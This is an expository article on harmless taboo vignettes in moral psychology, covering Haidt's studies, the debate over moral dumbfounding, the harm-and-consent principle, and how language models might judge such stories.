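# Harmless taboo acts between consenting adults and whether language models condemn them

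## The scenarios and the three ways a model can answer

A harmless taboo scenario is a short story about an act that breaks a strong social prohibition but hurts nobody. Moral psychologists use these stories to find out whether people condemn an act only when they see harm in it, or find some acts wrong regardless. More recently, researchers have given similar stories to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see what moral outlook training has given them. Psychologists call short scenarios that they ask people to judge vignettes.

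### The classic stories

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt opens *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) with the best-known vignette of this type. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are traveling in France on summer vacation from college. One night, alone in a beach cabin, they agree that having sex might be fun and would at least be a new experience. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which brings them closer. Haidt then asks the reader whether what they did was OK.

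Nearly every detail is there to block an objection. Julie and Mark use two kinds of contraception, so pregnancy and inbreeding are not a worry even if one fails. They decide together, so neither pressures the other, although the word "consent" never appears. They keep it secret, which protects their parents and friends from distress. They enjoy the sex, don't regret it and feel closer afterwards, which answers the fear that they will suffer for it later, and they do it only once, so there is no continuing affair. The text gives no ages, but an unpublished 2000 manuscript by Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy, excerpted in the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, describes the pair as adult siblings. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) quotes an interview in which Haidt names the two objections he heard most often, genetic abnormality and damage to the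 relationship, and points to the sentences that answer them.

A stipulation is a fact that the reader must take as given, such as "both wanted it" or "no one was hurt". Stipulations differ in strength between versions. The original story implies that no harm followed but doesn't say so. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also uses more explicit stories. In one, two adult siblings, Ann and Bob, kiss passionately once, and the last sentence rules out any bad effects for either of them, ever. The same paper makes Julie and Mark first cousins, because the researchers wanted less lopsided ratings. Two studies that cite "Julie and Mark" may therefore have asked about different acts.

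Two more classic cases come from *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993). In one, a car kills a family's dog outside their house, and the family, who have heard that dog meat tastes good, cook and eat it for dinner. In the other, a man buys a dead chicken at the supermarket every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. The case of the laboratory worker dates from the 2000 manuscript. In the version that Stanley and colleagues print, Jennifer is a research assistant in a medical school's pathology lab and a vegetarian for moral reasons. She sees a body that the lab will cremate the next day, thinks it irrational to waste edible meat, and takes a piece home to cook. The person had donated their body to science and died of a heart attack. Jennifer cooks the meat thoroughly, so she runs no risk of disease.

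These cases are usually grouped together, but they differ on consent. Julie and Mark could each have refused and did not. The man with the chicken acts alone, so he needs nobody's agreement. The chicken never agreed to anything, but most people who object to him would willingly have eaten it, so the offense seems to lie in what he does by himself. The family and Jennifer each act on a body that cannot consent, though Jennifer's donor had earlier agreed to research, but not to being eaten.

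Only cases like Julie and Mark's concern consenting adults in the strict sense. Studies still mix them with the others, usually as "harmless taboo violations", and this affects what their results can show. Someone who excuses Julie and Mark because both were willing can't excuse Jennifer for the same reason. The man with the chicken may be excused by someone who thinks that what people do alone is their own business and who has no view about consent.

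### The study in Brazil and Philadelphia

Haidt and colleagues wrote their stories to settle a dispute about what morality covers. Psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel held that people everywhere treat harm, rights and justice as moral matters and leave the rest to convention or personal taste. Richard Shweder, a cultural psychologist, thought this was true mainly in the secular West. He distinguished an ethics of autonomy, concerned with harm, rights and justice, from an ethics of community, concerned with duty and respect, and an ethics of divinity, which condemns acts that degrade or pollute a person even when they injure no one. Shweder had evidence from India, but Turiel's side had a good reply. Indian participants condemned a widow who eats fish, but they also believed that fish would stir her sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's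 spirit, so unlike Americans, they thought the act had a victim.

For the new study, the researchers therefore needed acts that offend people in both countries but that hardly anyone thinks harmful, and they needed to ask about harm directly. They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in the poor northeast of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its prosperous south; and Philadelphia. In each city they interviewed four groups of 30: adults aged 19 to 26 and children aged 10 to 12, each from a higher and a lower social class. The higher-class adults were all university students. Adults heard five harmless but offensive stories. Besides the stories about the dog and the chicken, one was about a woman who cuts up an old national flag for cleaning rags, and another was about a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. The fifth involves a brother and sister of unstated age,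 so it isn't counted here as a case about consenting adults, although the averages in the table include it.

After each story, the interviewer asked six questions. How wrong was it, if at all? Why? Was anyone hurt? Would it bother you to see it? Should someone stop or punish the person? If people in one country often do this and people in another never do, are both customs all right? The last two questions matter most, because a person who wants the actor stopped and thinks the act is wrong regardless of local custom is treating it as a moral offense rather than bad manners.

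| Adults | Wrong at all (%) | Stop or punish (%) | Wrong in any country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 91 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 63 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 78 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 85 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 40 | 19 | 14 |

These adults differed far more by class than by country. The three cities did not differ significantly on punishment. Philadelphia differed from the Brazilian cities on whether the act is wrong in any country, but only after the researchers excluded every answer in which a participant saw harm or was not bothered. The class gap was widest on individual stories. Ten percent of the Philadelphia students wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 80 percent of the poorer Philadelphians. For the man with the chicken, the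 figures were 27 and 80 percent. Haidt has since summarized the work, which was his dissertation, as finding much greater variation between classes within a nation than between Brazil and the United States.

Differences in perceived harm do not explain this. Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13 percent of cases, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm of any kind. The class gap also remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had called an act both harmless and bothersome. Differences in discomfort do not explain the students' verdicts either. Philadelphians reported being bothered more often than Brazilians did, yet the Philadelphia students were the most permissive adults in the study, apparently because they did not take their own discomfort as a reason to condemn.

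The Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or freedom of choice in 59 percent of their justifications, compared with 15 to 23 percent for the poorer adults in the three cities. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, a person's answer to "would it bother you?" matched their verdict on foreign customs 70 percent of the time, while their answer to "was anyone hurt?" matched it only 56 percent of the time. In the permissive groups, the answer about harm matched more often, at 66 percent compared with 55 percent for the answer about being bothered. Appeals to disgust, sin or the natural order were rare overall, but they were the most common kind of justification for the chicken story.

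The samples were small and the recruiting was uneven. In Philadelphia the interviewers stopped students on a university walkway and poorer adults outside a McDonald's, while in Porto Alegre the poorer group consisted of maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the students' homes. All the poorer Philadelphians were Black and all the students there were White, so class and race are confounded in that city. Porto Alegre provides a partial check, because everyone in its sample was White and the class gap was still large. The study supports the modest conclusion that many people condemn acts they themselves call harmless and many others do not. Any comparison between a model's answers and human answers therefore needs to specify which group of people it uses.

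Haidt later built a general theory of moral judgment, social intuitionism, partly on results like these. Haidt argues that a moral judgment usually begins as a quick feeling of approval or disapproval, without conscious reasoning, and that people reason about it afterward, when somebody asks them to justify it. They then reason like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Reasoning can still change judgments, mainly between people. One person's arguments can trigger a new intuition in another, though simply knowing that friends disapprove can also do this. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason privately to a verdict against their first intuition, but thinks this is rare. The theory describes how people judge, not how they should. Its most famous support is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a verdict while admitting that they have no reason to support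 it.

### What a language model is, and what it might reply

A language model computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a stretch of text, and it writes by adding one piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the story of Julie and Mark, it might produce an outraged survey response, a page of a philosophy seminar or a second story about the same cabin, since its training text contains all these kinds of writing. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good replies, ratings of its own replies, or written principles that the replies should follow. After that, it tends to answer the question in a fairly consistent voice.

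Moral attitudes can enter at either stage. Models can acquire them in the first without any moral instruction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that models pick up moral concepts from the statistics of ordinary text. That text very probably includes the classic vignettes and decades of commentary on them. Such familiarity can make a model's moral judgment look better than it is. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested four models, all well behind today's, and found that they matched human ratings on 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study but often failed to adjust their ratings when small wording changes altered the meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated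 the two similarly. A model's verdict on Julie and Mark in the original wording may also partly reflect recall.

If someone gives a model the story and asks whether the two did anything wrong, the model may answer, "Both are adults, both wanted it and nobody was hurt, so they did nothing wrong." This reply relies on the harm-and-consent principle, the view that an act is not wrong if everyone it affects is a competent adult who validly consents and it harms no one else. Many of the Philadelphia students made similar arguments.

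A model may instead condemn the act itself, as in "It was wrong, because sex between siblings is degrading and unnatural, whatever comes of it." This reply appeals to purity, the moral concern with degradation, contamination and the unnatural, which moral foundations theory counts as one of several distinct bases of moral judgment. "Purity-like" is the safer label for a model's reply, because a model can use these words without anything resembling disgust. Haidt and colleagues used a separate category for people who merely restated the rule, as in "it's wrong to eat your dog", and a model that replies only "incest is wrong" belongs there too.

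A third possibility is to hedge, or answer a request for a moral verdict without giving one, as in "Some people would object and others would call it a private matter; it depends on your values." A hedge can also sound like condemnation, as "Most societies forbid this" does, though it only reports a norm. The usual question, whether an act was "OK", makes such replies more likely because, as Stanley and colleagues point out, people may answer it by referring to laws or customs that they do not themselves endorse.

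A model can also condemn Julie and Mark without appealing to purity, by rejecting the stipulation, or judging the act as if a stated fact were false or impossible: "It was wrong, because a night like that is bound to damage their relationship." Royzman and colleagues found that human readers do this too. This reply appeals to harm but reaches the same verdict as an appeal to purity would, so a researcher who records only "wrong" or "not wrong" can't tell the two apart. Haidt's third question, whether anyone was hurt, helps distinguish them. A model that answers "no" and still condemns the act is not basing its verdict on harm done, though it may be basing it on the risk the two of them took.

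These labels describe what a model writes, which may not reflect how it reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some attached sophisticated moral justifications to choices that fit a much cruder kind of reasoning. A reply that mentions consent shows that the model can produce the argument from consent. To learn whether consent influenced the verdict, a researcher has to change only whether the adults in the story consent and see whether the verdict changes.

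## Moral dumbfounding and whether the acts are really harmless

Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy introduced moral dumbfounding in a 2000 manuscript and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons" (quoted in the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*). An interviewer can hear a person stick to a judgment when challenged, and can often see the puzzlement, but has to infer that the person has no supporting reasons, usually from an admission such as "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Most of the dispute over dumbfounding is about that inference.

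Other states of mind can look much like dumbfounding. A person may have a poor reason, such as that Julie could get pregnant despite two kinds of contraception. Even a weak reason means the person is not dumbfounded on the original definition. The philosopher Susan Dwyer uses a looser definition, which also covers people whose reasons connect only weakly with their verdict. A person may also have a reason but not state it, because they can't put it into words or because the interviewer has made it awkward to bring up. Or the interviewer may reject the reason a person gives. Someone who says "incest is wrong in itself" has named a principle, but an interviewer who wants to hear about injuries may not count it as an answer. Royzman and colleagues propose that a reason should count if it makes sense to the person who gives it and has some standing in existing moral traditions.

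### The interviews of 2000

The original evidence is thin. Murphy, then an honors student, interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Royzman and colleagues report 31 participants, while McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, reports a final sample of 30 and says the study was never published in peer-reviewed form.

The study had five tasks. Two were the stories of Julie and Mark and of Jennifer, the laboratory worker who eats part of a cadaver. Two more involved no moral question. In one, the student could drink from a glass of juice before and after the experimenter dipped a sterilized cockroach in it. In the other, the student could earn two dollars by signing and then tearing up a paper that sold their soul to Murphy and stated at the bottom that it was not a binding contract. The last task was a control, Kohlberg's dilemma in which Heinz must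 decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected people to rely on reasoning in the Heinz dilemma and on gut reactions in the other four tasks.

In each task the interviewer asked for a verdict or a decision, noted any argument the student gave, and then argued the other side. When a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer mainly replied that they had done no harm and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Afterward the students rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how much they had relied on reasoning or on a gut feeling.

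The share of people who said it was OK for Julie and Mark to have sex rose from 20 percent at first to 32 percent by the end. Royzman and colleagues take the remaining 68 percent as the study's estimate of dumbfounding. That figure is better read as a ceiling, because it includes everyone who still condemned the act, whether or not they had run out of reasons. The comparison with Heinz is more informative. Students made the fewest unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!", about Heinz, and significantly more about Julie and Mark. They also admitted least often in the Heinz task that they couldn't explain themselves, and significantly more often in the tasks about Julie and Mark, Jennifer and the soul. So an argumentative interviewer does not leave people speechless on every topic. But Heinz's dilemma offers plenty of reasons on both sides, while in the two taboo stories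 the interviewer had ruled out the reasons people give first.

Dumbfounding rates also depend heavily on the story. Across the eight vignettes in Haidt and Hersh (2001), they ranged from 7 to 60 percent of participants, according to Stanley and colleagues. Haidt told The Believer (2005) that some students were flustered and kept searching for a reason, while others were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" and calmly said that it was just wrong. The comfortable students don't strictly meet the definition of dumbfounding, which requires puzzlement. Later researchers have mostly dropped that requirement and counted anyone who condemns an act while admitting to having no reason.

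### The argument from dumbfounding

Haidt used these interviews to argue that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why it is wrong are separate processes. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. What Julie and Mark did was harmless.
2. The people who hear the story know that it was harmless.
3. They condemn it anyway.
4. They can give no reason that supports the verdict.
5. Therefore reasons did not produce the verdict, and a quick feeling probably did.

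The argument depends on two further assumptions, neither of them obvious. The first is that harm is the only reason worth considering, since otherwise people could still have other reasons to condemn an act once the harm is removed. The second is that people who judge for a reason can state it when asked.

The claim that people condemn the act is the safest of the numbered steps, though it holds only for a majority. In the later studies of the sibling case, between 60 and 80 percent of participants initially called the act wrong or not OK. A few of them were not giving their own view. One of Royzman's participants explained in an interview that by "not OK" he had meant only that the act went against the prevailing norm, which he did not share. The exact wording of the question may matter, and Kronqvist and Elgabsi point out in *The Difficulty of Understanding Complexity and Simplicity* that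 Haidt has changed it slightly from one publication to the next.

### Five meanings of "harmless"

An act can be harmless in at least five senses, and the sentences about Julie and Mark do not cover all of them.

| Sense of "harmless" | What the text provides | Does the text secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No actual harm | They enjoy it and feel closer afterward | Yes, up to the point where the story stops |
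| No expected harm | Two kinds of contraception | For pregnancy, but not for emotional damage or discovery |
| No harm to third parties | Secrecy, and almost no chance of a child | Yes, as long as the secret holds |
| No harm to the participants' characters or relationship | They feel closer; nothing about character | For their feelings at the time only |
| No harm from a general rule allowing such acts | Nothing | No |

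Haidt wrote in 2001 that the story makes it clear that no harm befell the pair. That is right about the time the story covers, but a reader may wonder whether harm came in the next ten years. The story of Ann and Bob's kiss addresses this in its last sentence.

The happy ending doesn't change how much harm Julie and Mark could have expected, because that depends on what they knew when they decided, and they did not know how the night would turn out. Stanley and colleagues compare them to a drunk driver who gets home safely. Most people still think the driver did wrong, even though nobody was hurt.

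The philosopher Daniel Jacobson thinks the siblings' use of contraception distracts readers from the real danger, which is to their relationship. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, reports that he also calls their conduct "reckless and licentious". Some participants in earlier studies by Royzman and others likewise called the siblings impulsive or irresponsible. The fact that the siblings felt closer afterward doesn't answer a criticism of their characters. It may not even show that the relationship was unharmed, since two people can feel closer and still have lost the relationship they had. Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that the story sets ideas about family and sexuality against each other, leaving participants "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded".

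The effects of a general rule allowing such acts are the hardest to stipulate away, because no fact about one night in a cabin bears on them. In Jennifer's case, Jacobson argues that people would be less willing to donate their bodies if they learned what she had done. One secret meal does not have that effect, but a rule that let laboratory staff eat donated bodies could hardly stay secret. Many people seem to think about incest in a similar way. Royzman and colleagues asked students who thought it inherently wrong to break a moral norm for fun, even when no one is hurt, to explain why. About 71 percent appealed to bad consequences overall. Royzman and colleagues also suggest a more charitable reading of the participants who brought up inbreeding although Julie was on the pill. These participants may have been explaining why incest is taboo, and assuming that the taboo applied to Julie and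 Mark.

### Whether readers believe it

Even when a story rules out a kind of harm, readers may not believe it. In their first study, Royzman and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates the story of Julie and Mark without asking for a moral verdict. The students rated how believable they found four outcomes, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the pair keeping their secret, 37 for their never having sex again, 25 for their relationship not suffering, and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one of the four at 40 or lower. The students also rated how such a night would affect the pair in real life, on a scale from −100 (completely confident of a bad effect) to 100 (completely confident of a good one). The average was −68.

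Readers also carry their knowledge of the world into stories that have nothing to do with incest, even very strange ones. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments in which people had trouble with a cat that eats carrots, even in a story where cats are vegetarians.

People can judge an act on the assumption that it is harmless even if they find that hard to believe, so it matters whether disbelief goes together with condemnation. In a second study, an interviewer questioned 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act, and told 19 of the 21 that the absence of harm was a given. At the end, all 21 still could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. But neither could five of the seven who did not condemn it, so a general suspicion that something would go wrong does not separate the two groups. Doubts about the relationship separate them much better, since 19 of the 21 who condemned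 the act had such doubts, compared with one of the seven who did not.

A third study, of 53 students, supports the same conclusion. Sixty percent could not believe that the relationship would be unaffected, while 40 percent accepted that it would be fine. The doubters were much more likely to have condemned the act four weeks earlier. Physical disgust was also associated with condemnation, but when the researchers analyzed both factors together, only doubt about the relationship remained significant. These studies used small samples from psychology classes, but they suggest that many participants did not know the act to be harmless, though a sizable minority did.

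Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) go further and argue that people see victims even in acts designed to have none. According to McHugh and colleagues' summary of the experiments, participants implicitly perceived harm in acts such as covering a Bible with feces or having sex with a corpse. This finding supports dyadic morality, the theory that people who judge an act wrong always perceive an agent harming a victim, and quickly imagine a victim if the story contains none.

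Readers may see the dead as victims. Royzman and colleagues cite a study of undergraduates who held that consciousness ends with death, but still granted that a man who had just died in a car crash knew at some level that he was dead. A reader who half-believes this could feel that Jennifer wrongs the donor, and might be too embarrassed to tell an interviewer.

These results are hard to reconcile with the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, where adults rarely named a victim other than the actor. Both findings can be true if people perceive harm implicitly but do not report it when asked. But then the theory becomes hard to refute, because a person's statement that nobody was hurt no longer counts against it. Some defenders claim only that harm explains most moral judgments. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) find this claim consistent with their data, but they do not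 see how it would explain dumbfounding.

People may also infer a victim because they have already judged the act wrong. Royzman and colleagues concede that many of their own participants may have done this, but reply that the belief in harm was still sincere and gave them a reason to disapprove. That answers the charge that the participants had no reason. But if they came to believe in the harm only after judging the act wrong, the belief did not cause the judgment, and Haidt's claim is about what causes moral judgments.

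### Condemning the risk

A reader can accept everything in the story and still object to the risk the characters took. Stanley and colleagues tested this possibility with Americans recruited online. In the first experiment, 238 people read about Jennifer and about Julie and Mark, who in this version are first cousins. They rated how likely it was that each act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong the act was. The correlation between the two ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer.

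Disgust correlated with judgments of wrongness at least as strongly as perceived risk did. In a second group of 205 people, wrongness in the cousins case correlated at 0.61 with perceived risk and at 0.80 with disgust. In the Jennifer case, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.71. Because disgust and perceived risk were also correlated with each other, Stanley and colleagues conclude that earlier research linking disgust to condemnation may have picked up the effect of risk. The results are also consistent with the opposite explanation, that disgust makes an act look risky.

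Another 200 people read four other vignettes, including Ann and Bob's, which explicitly rules out any bad effect. They still rated the likelihood of harm in that case at 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some may have disbelieved the story, and others may have been judging how the kiss could have turned out, but the question does not distinguish between the two.

Stanley and colleagues tested whether thinking about risk affects the verdict in an experiment with 636 people. Half read three ways the act could have caused harm: the contraception could have failed, the relationship could have suffered, or family and friends could have found out. The others read three neutral changes to the story, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average wrongness rating for Julie and Mark was 5.04 after the reminders of harm and 4.57 after the neutral changes. For Jennifer,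 it was 6.46 compared with 6.11. Both differences were statistically significant but small. People respond to risk, but most of the condemnation was there without the reminders.

Risk also has limits as a justification. Stanley and colleagues note that a sober person driving to the grocery store also puts others in danger, and nobody objects. Someone who condemns Julie and Mark for the risk they took needs to explain why it was too great or why they lacked a good enough reason to take it.

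### Whether people run out of reasons

Royzman and colleagues tested whether people really lack reasons for condemning the act. In their second study, they rebuilt the 2000 interview so that they could count reasons. They gave the 21 students who condemned the act a list of five harm-based reasons. The students could pick any of these, add their own, or choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Two chose that statement straight away. The interviewer went through the consent, contraception, secrecy and lack of regrets with the other 19, then told them it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and had them pick reasons again.

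None of the students changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from about two to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 said they had no strong reason, including the two who had said so straight away. Many would therefore have seemed dumbfounded, yet all 21 still expected bad consequences. Seventeen had also initially said that the act could have caused harm or that it breaks a moral rule. The interviewer's speech does not address either reason, but 15 of the 17 withdrew at least one of them. When the interviewer pointed out the mismatch, the students agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they had to answer on the assumption that nothing bad would happen. Royzman and colleagues liken the students' admission that they had no strong reason to a false confession.

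The interviewer in the 2000 study also ruled out one kind of reason by telling students that disgust does not make an act wrong. Royzman and colleagues point out that this is an odd position for Haidt's side to take, since his later theory counts purity as a moral concern in itself. They similarly object that drinking the cockroach juice is unpleasant even if the insect is sterile, and that unpleasantness is a good reason to refuse.

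The third study used a stricter test. The researchers counted students as having no supporting reason only if the students believed that the act would damage neither the relationship nor anyone's life, and also held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when someone gets hurt. Of the 53 students, 14 met both conditions, and ten of those 14 had said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one decided that harmless norm-breaking can be wrong after all, and one was the student who had only been reporting the norm. The fourth admitted that his answers were inconsistent but changed none of them. He is the only clear case of dumbfounding in the study, and one in 53 does not differ significantly from zero.

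The figure of one in 53 understates how common dumbfounding was among the people who could have shown it. People who approved of the act could not be dumbfounded, and these rules also excluded anyone who doubted that it was harmless or believed in the norm. Of the 14 students who accepted both that the act was harmless and that only harm makes such acts wrong, four counted as dumbfounded before the interviews and one after them. The other ten may be more telling, because they approved of the act, as those two beliefs imply.

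### The replies of McHugh and colleagues

Cillian McHugh, an Irish psychologist, and several co-authors have looked for stronger evidence of moral dumbfounding. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) measures it mainly by whether people openly admit that they have no reason for their judgment. In the last two studies, which replaced the interview with a computer task, 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample admitted this. The rates rise to 32 and 24 percent if unsupported declarations such as "it's just wrong" also count, but Royzman and colleagues regard these as clumsy statements of a principle. They have some evidence for this, since students who made such declarations were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when no one is hurt.

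McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman in 2020 with two objections. The first is that if social pressure can make people disown their reasons, it can also make them revise their answers to seem consistent. Four of the 53 students looked dumbfounded, which is significantly more than zero, until a researcher called them in and showed them their inconsistencies. The second is that agreeing with a reason does not show that a person judged because of it. In their example, a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, the man says, "Yeah exactly!", although he had already decided not to go.

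McHugh and colleagues therefore changed the rule for excluding participants. Royzman and colleagues had excluded anyone who endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason when a question offered one. McHugh and colleagues excluded only people who had also given that reason in their own words. In two further studies, they excluded people on grounds of harm only if they applied the harm-based reason consistently to other risky activities, including boxing and contact sports. To measure dumbfounding, they told participants that Julie and Mark had harmed no one and asked how the act could be wrong. Participants could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Those who chose the last answer were counted as dumbfounded.

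| Who remains in the analysis | Study 1 (110 people) | Study 2 (111 people) | Study 3 (502 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 dumbfounded (18%) | 21 (19%) | 88 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed neither reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Those who did not both state and endorse a reason | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| The same, but harm counts only if applied consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

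Royzman's rule leaves 118 people across the three studies, 11 of whom were dumbfounded. Those 11 are 1.5 percent of all 723 participants, roughly the rate Royzman and colleagues found, though nobody interviewed these 11 afterward. Under the looser rules, between 14 and 20 percent of the remaining participants were dumbfounded. So the two groups of researchers have much the same data but disagree about whom to exclude.

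Each rule gives some wrong results. Royzman's relies on which reasons people endorse, and that is a poor guide to what they conclude. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a reason that was supposed to make it wrong. The rule of McHugh and colleagues assumes that a reason someone has not written down played no part in their judgment, although people often have trouble putting reasons into words, especially about a subject they never discuss. The boxing test is weaker still, because it assumes people believe it is wrong for two people to do anything that might harm either of them, and hardly anyone believes that. A person can accept the risks of rugby and still think that a brother and sister should not risk their relationship. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold more specific principles about harm.

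The answer that counts as dumbfounded can also be read in more than one way. It comes right after a statement that no one was harmed, and similar remarks led Royzman's students to withdraw reasons they still held. "I can't think of a reason" is also a milder admission than "I have none." However, McHugh and colleagues report that dumbfounded answers in the 2017 interviews came with longer silences, more expressions of doubt and more attempts to find a reason. This supports the measure because it suggests that people dislike giving this answer and do not pick it out of laziness.

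The 2023 studies extended the measure beyond Western participants. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the dumbfounded answer for each story. In the trolley case, someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Julie and Mark | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | 19 | 21 | 17 | 31 |
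| India (181 people) | 11 | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253 people) | 12 | 19 | Not asked | Not asked |

Another 123 Chinese students read only Jennifer's story, and 38 percent of them gave the dumbfounded answer. In the third sample, the researchers replaced both taboo stories to avoid offense. The replacements were the story of the family that eats its dog, which dumbfounded 16 percent, and the story of the son who breaks his promise to his dying mother, which dumbfounded 9 percent. Between 39 and 50 percent of the people who read four stories were dumbfounded by at least one. All the samples came from universities or their graduates, and many people in the third were probably living in Dubai rather than their home countries.

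McHugh and colleagues show that every one of these rates is significantly above zero, but a few careless or tired participants would be enough to produce that result. The comparison with Heinz, which the course notes on dumbfounding rightly stress, is a stricter test. In the Chinese sample, Julie and Mark dumbfounded people no more often than Heinz, who steals a drug. In the Indian sample, the difference was seven percentage points. Pushing a man to his death, an extremely harmful act, left people without a reason at least as often as incest did. On this measure, then, dumbfounding is real but not especially tied to harmless acts.

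That fits the explanation McHugh and colleagues prefer, which is that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn to sort objects into kinds, through repeated practice. They can become fluent at this without ever hearing why an act is right or wrong. Taboo acts are an extreme case because people rarely discuss them. In January 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, and did not debate the arguments.

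### From missing reasons to missing causes

Even if a person believes the act was harmless, condemns it, and cannot say why, a reason may still have produced the judgment. People speak grammatically by following rules that most of them could not state, and they may judge in the same way. Stanley and colleagues make the related point that someone who cannot give a reason on the spot may still have one. McHugh and colleagues (2020) add that Haidt does not clearly separate the claim that conscious reasoning causes moral judgments from the claim that reasons do. Dumbfounding is evidence against the first claim, but a judgment made instantly may still depend on whether somebody was hurt.

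Haidt and Bjorklund later described a further experiment, which the 2000 manuscript mentions but does not report. According to the course notes, students doing a distracting attention task became dumbfounded more often but judged the stories no differently. If that holds, people need mental effort to explain a verdict but not to reach one. Seven experiments in McHugh's thesis, four on mental load and three on other ways to help or hinder the search for reasons, together gave only weak support to the theories they tested. Even a clear result would fit Haidt's view and the comparison with grammar equally well, because a speaker doing sums will still speak correctly but find it harder to explain the rule.

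## Consent and whether it makes an offensive act permissible

The usual defense of Julie and Mark is that both of them wanted it and nobody got hurt. The harm-and-consent principle turns that defense into a general rule. An act is not wrong if:

1. everyone directly involved is a competent adult;
2. they all know the facts that matter to the decision;
3. they all agree freely, without force, threats or heavy pressure; and
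4. the act harms nobody else.

The first three clauses describe valid consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* lists much the same conditions: a person must be capable of autonomous decisions, must agree voluntarily and must understand what she is authorizing. An adult who meets these conditions can permit things that would otherwise violate her rights, such as surgery. The fourth clause is ambiguous because "harm" can mean several things in these stories.

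Under this principle, an act that meets all four clauses is not wrong, but an act that fails one is not necessarily wrong. For example, someone who lies to a friend to get her to a surprise party leaves her uninformed but hardly wrongs her. Sex without valid consent, however, is wrong because it violates the other person's right over their own body. Everyone in this debate agrees that consent is necessary for sex to be permissible, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

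All four clauses go back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill applied this only to people with mature faculties. He held that such people may join together for any purpose that harms no outsider, provided they are of full age and nobody has forced or deceived them. His one limit on consent was that people cannot validly sell themselves into slavery.

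Suppose different families adopted a brother and sister as infants, and the two meet at thirty and start a relationship, using contraception. If they know they are siblings, they meet the first three clauses as well as Julie and Mark do. If they don't know, it is unclear whether they meet the information clause. They satisfy Mill's wording because nobody deceived them, but they are mistaken about something most people would want to know. Philosophers disagree about such mistakes. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev argue that false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but that mere ignorance does not.

 

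*Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance* defends a stronger view, that neither false beliefs nor ignorance compromise autonomy. Siblings who mistakenly believe they are unrelated would therefore have full autonomy on this view, but not on Keren and Lev's. The discussion from here on assumes that the siblings raised apart know they are siblings.

### What the law may ban and what is wrong

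Mill's principle limits what society may do to people, whether through legal penalties or "the moral coercion of public opinion". Mill would therefore object to neighbors who hound a couple as well as to a court that jails them, but he would let the neighbors argue with the couple, plead with them or avoid them. A person can accept all of this and still think the couple did wrong, as many people do about adultery. The Philadelphia students whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed made the same distinction. They called the offensive acts wrong about twice as often as they wanted someone to stop or punish the actor.

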